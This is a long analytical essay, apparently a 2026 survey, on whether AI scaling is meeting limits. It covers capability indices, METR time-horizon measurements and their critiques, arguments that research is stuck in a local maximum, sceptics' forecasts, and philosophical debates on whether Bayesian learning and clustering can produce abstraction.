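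The ECI kept rising after that study. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, so scores near the top rose by 20 points in the fourteen months between those two models and by another 16 in roughly the year after GPT-5. The overall score hides some unevenness, as GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167.

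These scores have not flattened, but they have not jumped to match the loss either. If OpenAI's base models have been improving several times faster since February 2026, one might expect the ECI to have risen faster too. Three METR researchers offered an explanation on 5 December in a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. According to Techkoll's summary, they say that a model's score depends on how good its base model is and how effectively it uses extra tokens to reason, and that the balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

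As a hypothetical example, suppose the index rises by 15 points a year. In 2025, 14 of those points come from better reasoning and 1 from a better base model. In 2026, 8 come from reasoning and 7 from the base model. The index rises at the same rate in both years, although gains from reasoning have almost halved. If METR's hypothesis is correct, steady overall progress could hide diminishing returns from one of its sources.

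The ECI frontier also mixes companies together. The blogger nostalgebraist separates them in a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's trend became about twice as steep in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's steepened by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. The two doublings happened at different companies, so they don't amount to a fourfold speedup of the industry's frontier. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was late in scaling up the same kind of reinforcement learning, whereas METR mostly credits AI's help with research.

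A one-time gain from reinforcement learning should make Anthropic's trend line steeper but leave it straight, as happened with OpenAI. If AI systems are speeding up their own development, the line should keep getting steeper. It isn't yet clear which explanation is right, because there is only about a year of data since Anthropic's change of pace and most of what METR saw is secret.

### The length of tasks

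METR's best-known measure describes ability in terms of human working time. Researchers give models software tasks and record how long skilled people take to do them. They then fit a curve for the probability that a model succeeds at a task of length t:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number h is the model's 50% time horizon, because P is one half when t equals h. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure that METR researcher David Rein explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *47* (2026). This is how long the task takes a person. The model may finish much sooner, and it has only an even chance of finishing correctly. People who want reliable help care more about the 80% horizon, which can be far shorter. If β is 0.6, it is about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

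When METR introduced the measure in early 2025, it estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or more than tripled each year. METR's current estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, according to KIberblick, which means the horizon grows about tenfold each year. The horizon has grown faster since companies began to rely on reinforcement learning.

METR acknowledges problems with the measure, noting in the full title of its latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One problem is that the formula depends on the point where a model succeeds half the time, and to locate it researchers need enough tasks that the model often fails. Long tasks are expensive to write and to time, and once a model solves nearly everything in the collection, its horizon becomes a guess about untested tasks.

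The human completion times are also a weak point, because METR averages only the successful attempts and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the calculation with the uncertainty included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Opus 4.5's horizon anywhere between about 2 and 11 hours.

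The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons equally raises or lowers the line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might change the slope. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the horizon has grown faster than the chart shows.

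A steady doubling time need not mean steady improvement either. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some early progress look more impressive than it was, but it doesn't explain away recent progress, because Opus 4.5 was already past the 2-to-30-minute range.

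The most serious objection is that the benchmark only includes tasks a program can mark, which leaves out much of the vague, interrupted work that people do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the benchmark with newly published internal data from OpenAI and Google. Converting the best ECI score of 1 September 2026 into a time horizon gives 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon OpenAI measured in its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The gaps fall to 33 and 41 times when he compares the same models on both sides. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict.

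The comparison has weaknesses of its own. The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting one index to another, not from direct measurement. An 80% threshold is also hard to reach in real work, where some requests are impossible or too unclear for anyone to complete. If 15% are like this, a model has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Four months at one company is also a short period for judging a trend. But even if these problems account for most of the gap, Naam has good reason to warn against treating a 26-hour horizon as a description of what a model can do unsupervised in an office.

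SWE-CoWork, a recent benchmark set in a simulated company, shows the same contrast within one test. KIberblick reports that the best coding agents pass almost two thirds of the individual checks but fully complete only 8 of 101 tasks. Some of this gap arises because an agent must pass every check to complete a task. If a task has six independent checks and an agent has a two-thirds chance of passing each, it completes the task only 9% of the time. At 90% per check, it would do so 53% of the time. A low completion rate can therefore coincide with rapid improvement, and is weak evidence for or against a ceiling.

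### The case that scaling is meeting limits

The AI100 report of November 2026, the latest from a Stanford study that assesses the field about every five years, says that scaling is meeting limits. Whether the measurements contradict this depends on what companies are scaling. If they are building larger pretrained models by the same methods, much of the evidence supports that claim. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat for almost three years, GPT-4.5 gained less from its size than o1 did from reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has advanced the frontier with fairly modest training runs. The scaling law itself implies diminishing returns, so this is mainly a resource limit, and pushing it back is expensive.

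The ECI and the task-length trend both contradict the claim that extra spending of any kind has stopped producing more capable models. Progress could still slow. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of the training budget, so companies could multiply it quickly without spending much more overall. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget, unless researchers find more efficient methods. If its growth slows, the time horizon should take longer to double, which had not happened by METR's November 2026 update.

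## Whether research is stuck on one approach

OpenAI got past its pretraining stall by adding reinforcement learning to the same kind of network, pretrained on the same task. Critics see this as another case of researchers refining one approach because it already works, and they think this pattern will lead researchers to a local maximum.

A local maximum is a point where no small change improves results, so a field that is still improving hasn't reached one. The claim that AI research is stuck must therefore mean that researchers are improving an approach with a lower ceiling than some alternative. Because their results keep getting better, they have little reason to doubt the approach, and switching would at first make their results worse.

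### How a better method can lose

Take two invented methods. With computing power C, the established one has an error rate of 10·C^(−0.10) per cent, and a rival has 20·C^(−0.15).

| Computing power | Established method | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| 1,000× | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| 1,000,000× | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000,000× | 1.3% | 0.9% |

The rival is better in the long run, but it performs worse than the established method until computing power has grown about a millionfold. A careful lab could still spot its promise earlier because its error falls faster, shrinking by a factor of 2.8 over the first thousandfold increase, compared with 2.0 for the established method. But someone has to pay for those larger runs while the rival is still behind, and without the years of tuning that the established method has had.

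Hardware can also influence which approach succeeds. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks were poorly suited to the available hardware for decades, until researchers began training them on graphics chips, which engineers had designed for video games but which were also good at the arithmetic involved.

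*What Actually Works* argues that fit with graphics chips also decided which designs reached commercial language models between 2023 and 2025. Memory-saving versions of attention spread, while models that replace attention entirely with a fixed-size memory did not. Millidge (2026), in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling*, explains that on Nvidia's chips, moving data in and out of memory is the tightest constraint and storing it is the loosest. On chips from Groq and Cerebras, the order is reversed. A model that stores a huge number of weights but uses only a few for each token therefore suits Nvidia's chips much better than Cerebras's. If Cerebras had dominated the market, the leading models might look quite different.

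### Where researchers' attention went

Researchers can also crowd into one approach. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked for crowding in 7,180,635 computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025, 73,089 peer reviews, and the publication histories of 3.7 million authors. They picked out the ten most distinctive words in each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally the field's attention was divided among those words. A Gini of 0 means that every word gets the same attention, and a value near 1 means that a few words get nearly all of it.

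The Gini coefficient barely moved for decades, even when deep learning took off in 2012. It then rose from 0.26 in 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, to 0.33 in 2025. For comparison, four topics that attract 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of papers have a Gini of 0.25, while shares of 8%, 17%, 27% and 48% give about 0.33. Attention has narrowed, but the field is still far from working on only one thing. AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to over 55% in the same years.

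The study also labelled authors by their main field in each year (AI, systems or theory) and counted 918,862 changes of label, of which 53.8% ended in AI. Moves into AI therefore outnumbered moves out by at least about 70,000. This is less dramatic than the percentage may suggest, because up to half of all moves could have ended in AI even if the field had lost as many people as it gained.

Lu and colleagues make the boldest claim, that breakthroughs use up ideas. They count a noun as a living idea once at least ten papers use it in each of two consecutive years, and as a dead one after three years below that level. The number of living ideas grew after AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, and again after the transformer. They fitted a curve with a ceiling to each rise, and both times the number later fell below that ceiling, slightly after AlexNet and steeply after the transformer.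 It seems to be bending downward again in the era of large language models, but they say they have too few years of data to be sure. They found a similar cycle in structural biology. They think a bigger breakthrough captures more of the field's attention and leaves less variety to combine into the next one.

The ceiling in this study is a count of nouns. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) points out that this count is not a limit on what AI systems can do, that researchers can describe a new method in old words, and that the data leave out unpublished work in industry, where much of the leading research now happens. A noun can also die because something better has replaced what it named. The count for 2024 may be too low, because a noun must also appear in ten papers from 2025 to count as alive in 2024, and the December 2025 snapshot probably lacked some of those papers.

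The study is good evidence that researchers' attention has narrowed, but it can't show that they passed over a better method. The study dates the breakthroughs to 2012, 2017 and around 2022, so narrower attention had not yet lengthened the wait between them.

### How far back the critics would go

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander treats AI methods as a family tree. The best-known critics disagree about how far back the right branch split off if language models are the wrong one.

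Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, would keep neural networks but change how they learn. He objects that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent learns to predict what will happen and tests its predictions by acting. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver proposed agents that learn mostly from long streams of their own actions and the results, and keep learning after deployment. The limit they describe is in training more than in architecture. Developers have moved some way towards Sutton's position by using reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, although they still start from a model of human text.

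Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company, would keep deep learning but give up on generating text token by token as the route to intelligence. One of his reasons is that errors accumulate as a model writes. He wants systems built around a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. The system could then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. LeCun's designs predict a simplified description of what comes next, without the fine detail. In a video of a street, for example, no model can predict how every leaf will move, and leaving out the leaves lets the model use more of its capacity to predict the movement of the cars.

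François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, would combine deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that reproduces a few examples. Given that 3 becomes 7 and 5 becomes 11, it might find "double it and add one", which also works on numbers in the billions. The search is difficult because 50 building blocks can form about 10¹⁷ ten-step programs, so Chollet would have a neural network suggest which ones to try first. Marcus also favours hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he wrote that these hybrids were starting to rise while faith in scaling had dissipated.

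Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, argues that deep neural networks are a poor basis for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. One of Sublime's examples is AlphaStar, a program that beat leading players at the video game StarCraft II but at first could play only one of the game's three races, on maps it already knew. Even weak human players can cope with a new map. The example shows that AlphaStar's training was narrow, but not that a neural network trained on more varied maps would also have failed.

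None of these alternatives had caught up with language models across a broad range of tasks by December 2026. Their weak results can't settle whether research is stuck on the wrong approach. The alternatives may simply be worse, or, as critics can argue, they may have lagged because money and effort went elsewhere. In 2024 Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, partly because language models had drawn attention away from everything else.

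### A sceptic's dated forecasts

Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*, published in March 2025, argued that no known way of improving AI would be enough for AGI. It included unusually specific predictions, which are easier to check.

Ruthenis expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 by even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and the same pattern to continue through GPT-6. The forecast did well at first for pretraining, since OpenAI's loss stayed almost flat until 2026, but it did badly for the finished models, whose capability scores kept climbing. However, Ruthenis had allowed for "meaningless benchmark jumps", so higher scores alone could not prove the forecast wrong.

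Ruthenis first overestimated AI's progress in mathematics, then underestimated it. He thought AI would probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2025, but the best models were then solving only about 40% of the problems outside its hardest tier. He also expected that longer chains of thought would not get mathematics "solved", and said that if they did, his other predictions might be invalid. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results from ten days in November 2026, including a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis and proofs that separate major classes in algebraic complexity theory. Mathematics isn't solved in the strictest sense, because people still chose the problems and supplied the first strategies, and some famous questions remain open. But it is far closer to solved than Ruthenis expected,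 close enough to cast doubt on his other predictions.

Ruthenis deserves credit for naming that test in advance. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains that many sceptics don't. They used to say they would worry when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. When it did, they said nobody had ever doubted it could and picked a new test.

The bear case has held up best on generalisation. Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning would not carry over much to areas where answers are hard to check. The blogger kruer (2026) made a similar argument in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, written after AI had solved that problem about fluid flow. A theorem is the best possible case for an AI agent, because its statement specifies exactly what counts as success and software can check the proof. Most work has no such specification, and writing one can take more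 work than doing the job. According to kruer, processor projects typically employ about three engineers on specification and validation for every one on design. The argument fits the slower progress on unusual machine-learning exercises and on real office work, though the measures of both have problems.

The solved problems count against the stronger claim that models succeed only where their training data contain the solution. The training data could not have included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one.

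In a September 2025 comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis called the rapid progress "indisputable" but was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI. He still gave them about a 20% chance of leading to some transformative or disastrous outcome. He expects that in the 2030s language models will be useful tools and someone will find a different approach, but it is too early to check those predictions.

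Ruthenis wasn't alone in guessing low. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's January forecast for the length of software tasks AI could do already looked too low by early March.

### What labs would do if scaling failed

Alexander argues that even if critics are right that language models can't reach AGI, this might not delay it by much. Labs have no reason to gamble on unproven methods while the present one repays their spending. If it stopped doing so, they would spend a few confused months trying ideas they already had, and then progress would continue. They would also already have the computing power, and Alexander thinks most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up.

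To estimate how long a new approach might take to appear, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is

P = T / (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives an even chance of an equally important advance within the next nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives an even chance within sixteen years and a one-in-four chance within about five.

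The same formula gives a one-in-four chance that nothing as important as the transformer appears for another 27 years. Alexander treats his estimates of the wait as upper bounds because the field has far more researchers than before and AI can increasingly help them. Lu and colleagues would object that extra researchers help less if they all pursue the same approach, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

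OpenAI's stall gives Alexander's view some support, because reinforcement learning, which ended the stall, was an old idea. But adopting it was a small step, since developers could add it to the models they already had. It took 26 years for computers to become fast enough for backpropagation, and other unused ideas may also need further inventions before they work.

Alexander's and Ruthenis's timelines are closer than their titles suggest. Ruthenis guessed that the missing insights were few and would take 5 to 15 years, arriving between 2030 and 2040. Alexander's median estimates are 2035 and 2042. They disagree about whether language models will get there first.

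### Repairs that add up

Millidge argues that the main purpose of architecture research is to find and remove whatever would stop a larger model from learning, rather than to try small changes and keep whatever scores better.

Depth is a good example. In a simple network each layer transforms the output of the one before, so the effects multiply. If every layer shrinks a signal by 10%, only about one part in 38,000 is left after a hundred layers, and if every layer enlarges it by 10%, it grows almost 14,000-fold. Either way the network can't learn properly. In 2015 researchers made much deeper networks trainable by having each layer add a small update to a running total instead of replacing it. Transformers use the same method, and their running total is called the residual stream.

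The remedy later became a bottleneck, because everything a model computes about a token has to fit into that one list of numbers. Newer designs keep several such lists in parallel, and the model learns how to combine them. Another repair, called mixture of experts, uses only a small part of the network for each token. Millidge estimates that the largest models without it have hundreds of billions of weights and the largest with it have about ten trillion. The amount of compute that attention needs for long inputs has been harder to fix. Repairs so far have reduced it without changing how it grows with input length.

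Some fixes to the transformer barely affect a small model's loss but keep a large model from breaking down in training. Anyone who kept only changes that improved scores immediately would have rejected them, so researchers evidently do look further ahead than the local-maximum argument assumes. But all these fixes leave the transformer recognisable, and they don't rule out a better architecture.

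In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), Millidge suggests that the transformer may be one of the simplest of many designs that can learn almost any sequence and train efficiently on parallel hardware. If so, switching to another of these designs would mostly change how efficiently models reach a given ability. Critics looking for an approach with a higher ceiling would do better to change what models learn from, as Sutton would.

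### Whether it is still the approach of 2022

Language models in 2026 are still pretrained transformers, as they were in 2022, but developers have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning and long chains of thought, and newer models also work as agents that use software tools. Millidge notes that "scaling" has at various times meant more weights, more or better data, more reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought, although only the relationship between model size, amount of data and pretraining loss follows a well-established scaling law.

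Chollet has long treated the change as a real break. When OpenAI's o3 did well on an ARC test in December 2024, he wrote that no amount of extra computing power would have got the same result from GPT-4, and suggested that o3 was searching for programs written in ordinary language. On that view, the critics were right about the models of 2022, and developers got past the limit by adopting part of what the critics had recommended. Marcus could say the same of systems in which a language model writes proofs and a symbolic program checks them. A defender of scaling can say the same systems show that the transformer went further than the critics thought possible. Both sides are describing the same history, but they define the approach differently.

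The vagueness also affects the best-known survey on the question. In March 2025 the AAAI, a leading scientific society for AI, published a report on the future of the field in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed in producing AGI (AAAI, 2025). According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the 475 respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies. The Decoder reports that 53% were in North America and that the panel behind the report worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as the first reasoning models were coming out.

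University researchers may have less reason than company staff to talk up the products, but they also see less of the unreleased work. The question's wording is a bigger problem because it covers every current approach, not only language models, and is limited to scaling them up. A respondent could tick "very unlikely" either because they expected the missing piece to be more learning by trial and error, which developers were about to add, or because they thought neural networks would never be enough.

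## Whether clustering and Bayesian priors can yield abstraction

People who think neural networks will never be enough often rely on an argument about learning itself. It concerns abstraction, meaning a representation of what different cases have in common that a learner can apply to cases unlike those it learned from. The argument runs as follows:

1. Systems that learn from data group similar cases and shift probability between hypotheses as evidence comes in.
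2. Shifting probability can't add a hypothesis that was missing at the start, and grouping uses only the features the system already has.
3. Abstraction requires new concepts.
4. Therefore these systems can't abstract.

If the argument is sound, the limit is fundamental.

### A true rule with a prior of zero

A learner's hypothesis space is the set of explanations it can consider, and its prior is the weight it gives each of them before seeing the data. To apply Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability of the data under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to one.

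Suppose someone chooses the rule "powers of two" for numbers from 2 to 100 and draws four examples at random from the numbers that fit: 16, 4, 64 and 8. In that range, six numbers are powers of two, 25 are multiples of four and 50 are even, so the probability of each draw is 1/6, 1/25 or 1/50, depending on the hypothesis. One learner has never considered powers of two, and another gives that hypothesis a prior of 1%.

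| Hypothesis | Prior without the rule | After four examples | Prior with the rule | After four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50% | 5.9% | 49.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiples of four | 50% | 94.1% | 49.5% | 14.0% |
| Powers of two | 0% | 0% | 1% | 85.1% |

Four examples are enough for the second learner to favour the right rule, but the first will never find it, because it gave that rule a prior probability of zero and no data can raise it. More data can even make the first learner more confident in a wrong answer. After ten examples it would assign 99.9% probability to multiples of four, and if a 2 then turned up, it would become certain that the rule was even numbers.

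Grouping has a similar weakness. Suppose a system has to sort pairs of whole numbers into "same" and "different" by plotting each pair on a grid and grouping nearby points. The nearest neighbours of (5, 5) are (4, 5), (6, 5), (5, 4) and (5, 6), which are all "different", while (90, 90) belongs with (5, 5) but lies far away. The system could give every "same" pair its own group, but that wouldn't help with numbers it hasn't seen. A programmer could make the task trivial by replacing each pair with the difference between its two numbers, because every "same" pair would become 0, but then the programmer would have done the abstraction instead of the system.

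### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975). On the usual account, a child learning the made-up word "dax", which applies to red, square things, guesses that it means "red and square" and checks the guess against examples. But a child who can make that guess already has both concepts and can combine them, so the child learns from the examples only which word goes with the combination. Fodor concluded that people are born with their basic concepts and that experience merely triggers them. Critics objected that nobody could be born with the concept of a carburettor. Whoever is right, Fodor's argument applies to people as well as machines, so it can't show that machines lack something people have.

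Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) raised a problem about which concepts to use. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Until that date, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two predict different colours for emeralds first examined later. People find green the more natural category, but the data alone don't favour it.

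In the 1960s, Satosi Watanabe proved a related result about grouping called the ugly duckling theorem. Given two swans and a duckling, we can count every possible group of these birds as a feature its members share. Any two birds then share exactly two features: membership in their pair and membership in the trio. The swans are therefore no more alike than a swan and the duckling until someone decides which features matter.

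Karl Popper's followers ask where hypotheses come from. Popper held that science advances when people guess bold explanations and try to refute them. The physicist David Deutsch has used this view to argue that Bayesian methods can't produce general intelligence. Bayes' rule requires a list of hypotheses whose probabilities add up to one, and in 1900 nobody's list included general relativity. A Bayesian could reserve 10% for "something nobody has thought of", but couldn't update that 10% properly, because an unstated theory doesn't assign a probability to the data.

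In *Trading Spaces*, Clark and Thornton (1993) explained in statistical terms why some patterns are so hard to find. One of their examples has two input numbers and an output of 0 or 1. The last column below recodes the inputs.

| First number | Second number | Output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

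The first number doesn't help predict the output, and the second helps only a little. The difference between them predicts it perfectly, because the output is 1 exactly when the difference is 1. A learner can find direct patterns by counting, but to find a pattern in the relation between inputs, it must first recode them. The possible recodings include every computer program. In parity problems, the output also depends on a relation between the inputs. When Clark and Thornton gave a network 12 of the 16 cases of a parity problem, it usually learned those 12 and failed on the other four. They argued that any learner without built-in knowledge of its subject would face the same difficulty.

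Clark and Thornton argued that a learner can still find such patterns by working through a series of easier tasks, each of which produces a recoding that simplifies the next. They suggested that human language and culture do this on a large scale by preserving recodings that earlier people found.

Marcus thinks deep learning lacks rules with variables. Someone who understands x = y + 2 can apply it to any value of y. In a 2018 essay for Nautilus, he repeated a warning from 2012 that deep learning would probably struggle with ideas such as "sibling" and "identical to". He also said that experiments he first published in 1998 still held. In one, he trained a network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. People who see 1010 copied as 1010 and 0110 as 0110 expect 1111 to give 1111, but the network gave 1110. Each output unit had its own weights, and the unit for the last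 digit had only been trained to produce 0, so what the other units had learned about copying didn't carry over to it.

### Why every learner needs a prior

Goodman's puzzle has a mathematical counterpart in the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose an unknown rule assigns yes or no to each of eight inputs, and a learner has seen six of the answers. Four rules still fit, because each of the two missing answers could be yes or no. If all four are equally likely, any guess about an unseen input has an even chance of being right, whatever method the learner uses. More generally, David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible rules, every learning method is equally accurate on cases it hasn't seen.

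A learner with no preference between rules therefore can't generalise. This limit is fundamental and applies to people too. The security company Pentera reasonably concludes in a blog post that AI can learn well but not universally well. In its account, deep learning succeeds because networks tend to prefer simple, smooth functions, which happen to suit much real data, but the same preference becomes a liability when the data change.

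The theorem doesn't imply that engineers must build in separate knowledge for every task. It averages over all possible rules, and nearly all of them are random lists of answers. Twenty yes-or-no inputs allow 2^1,048,576 rules, but there are fewer than 2^1,001 computer programs of up to 1,000 bits, so almost no rule has a short description. The rules that scientists and engineers care about often have one. A general preference for short descriptions can therefore work across many subjects, although it would fail in a world of random rules.

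### Hypotheses that nobody has listed

The argument's claim about reweighting treats a hypothesis space as a list written out in advance. The cognitive scientist Amy Perfors and her colleagues point out that a space can also be latent, meaning that the learner can generate the hypotheses but hasn't yet generated most of them. They compare a latent space to a typewriter, which can produce *The Tempest* even if nobody has typed it.

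In the number example, a learner could build rules from ten symbols, all equally likely at each step, without being given a list of rules. If "multiples of four" takes three symbols, its prior probability is one in a thousand. If "powers of two" takes five, its prior is one in 100,000. "Multiples of four" therefore starts out 100 times more probable, but the four examples are about 300 times more probable under "powers of two", so the learner ends up preferring "powers of two", the right rule, by about three to one.

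Fodor could reply that the concept was there all along, since the symbols could express it. That is true, but it greatly weakens the claim about abstraction. If a concept counts as old whenever a learner could have built it from parts, general relativity wasn't new either, because Einstein could state it in existing mathematics and German.

The most general version of this idea uses a programming language. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over all programs in which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Every rule that a computer can follow then has a prior above zero. But the learner still has to find the right program, and as Aaronson explains in Plus Magazine's *Information is complexity*, mathematicians have proved that no general method can find the shortest program for every set of data. Replacing the list with a language lets the learner search for rules that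 the list left out, but the search may take far too long.

*Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) describes working systems based on this idea. Tenenbaum has spent 25 years building Bayesian models of thought, and his group now writes them as probabilistic programs, which combine symbols and variables with calculations about uncertainty. A language model translates a description of a situation into such a program, and a separate procedure draws conclusions from it. Another system builds a new model for each unfamiliar situation from parts of older ones. Tenenbaum doubts that scaling language models is the best route to humanlike intelligence, partly because people and animals start life with brains built for modelling the world. But his objection is to where language models start, and his own systems show that Bayesian methods can do more than choose from a fixed list.

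### Learning the prior

A learner can also use data to improve its prior. In 2007, Charles Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum showed how to do this with hierarchical Bayesian models. These models have hypotheses about individual cases and more general hypotheses about what such cases tend to be like. Their example, which goes back to Goodman, was a stack of bags filled with coloured marbles.

In a simple version, a learner considers two general hypotheses. Either every bag contains marbles of a single colour, black or white with equal chance, or every bag is an even mixture of the two. The learner starts 99% sure that the bags are mixed. It then draws four marbles from each of three bags and gets four black, four white and four black. Each result has a probability of 1/2 if bags have a single colour and 1/16 if they are mixed. Each bag therefore favours the single-colour hypothesis by 8 to 1, and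 all three together favour it by 512 to 1. The learner is now about 84% sure that bags have a single colour.

The model then draws one black marble from a new bag. It now gives the next marble a 92% chance of also being black, up from the 50.5% it would have given before drawing from any other bags. The twelve marbles from other bags have changed how it generalises from a single marble in this one, so it has learned something about bags in general. Kemp and colleagues used the same method to model how children, after learning some names for objects, come to assume that a new name covers things of the same shape.

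A critic can object that the two general hypotheses were built in from the start. Adding another level would let the learner acquire those too, but the top level must always be supplied in advance. This is another consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies equally to people, whose starting assumptions came from evolution. In practice, the generality of the top level matters most. A language for writing programs, for example, rules out very little.

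### What grouping can produce

Clustering can find groups defined by something that isn't recorded in the data, as well as groups that visibly share features. Suppose half the patients at a clinic have flu. Patients with flu have a 90% chance of a fever and, independently, a 90% chance of a cough. For the other patients, each chance is 10%, also independently. Across the whole clinic, 41% of patients have both symptoms, whereas only 25% would if the symptoms were independent overall. Among flu patients alone, 81% have both, which is the 90% of 90% expected from independent symptoms. Given at least three symptoms of this kind, a clustering program can detect the two groups without any record of who has flu.

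The alignment researcher John Wentworth treats this as a basic form of abstraction. A hidden variable is a good summary if, for anyone who knows its value, the separate observations carry no further information about each other. The program has introduced a variable that wasn't in its data, contrary to the premise that grouping only rearranges what is there. (Whether the variable is also a cause is a separate question.)

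The program still needs someone to tell it that fevers and coughs are worth recording. Wentworth proposes applying the method repeatedly, first to find summaries of raw data such as camera pixels, then to find summaries of those summaries. But the method still needs correlations. If the two numbers in a pair are random, they have no correlation for a hidden variable to explain, so the method won't discover "same or different" from the pairs alone.

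Layers of processing offer another route to abstraction. Buckner's *Empiricism without Magic* starts with a puzzle from John Locke, who wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be "all and none of these at once", where "these" are equilateral, scalene and every other kind of triangle. George Berkeley mocked this as a contradiction. He and David Hume thought that people reason with particular triangles that stand in for the rest, but neither could explain how the mind picks suitable ones.

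Buckner's solution is a process he calls transformational abstraction, which he thinks deep convolutional networks, the kind behind modern image recognition, carry out. Such a network applies the same small detector at every position in a picture, then often keeps only the strongest response in each area. If a detector for vertical edges gives 0, 0, 9, 0 across four positions, the result is 9, and it is still 9 if the edge moves one place to the right and the responses become 0, 0, 0, 9. After many such layers, the representation of a chair changes little when the chair moves, turns or changes colour. The network uses a series of transformations to make different chairs more alike, without forming a picture of a chair with contradictory properties.

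Buckner's other example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players often explain their moves with abstractions such as "influence" and "connection". Even without searching through future moves, AlphaGo's network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong conventional program that simulated over 100,000 games per turn. Good moves depend on patterns that can appear in many different arrangements of stones, so sorting positions by surface resemblance would hardly have been enough.

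This is good evidence that networks can form abstract categories, which is all Buckner claims. He says general intelligence needs other components. His examples also show the value of a suitable prior, because engineers decided in advance that a convolutional network should use the same detector everywhere. Marcus could accept all this, since he has always granted that deep learning is good at perceptual classification, and his challenge is about relations and variables.

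### What trained networks have learned

Researchers can sometimes answer that challenge by working out what a trained network computes. The classic case is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed in 2023. It had learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Their task used 113 numbers instead of 12, and they trained the network on the answers for only 30% of the possible pairs. At first it memorised those answers and failed on the other pairs. Much later in training, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right.

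Inside, the network had turned each number into an angle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, the position of 2. The network combined angles with standard trigonometric identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

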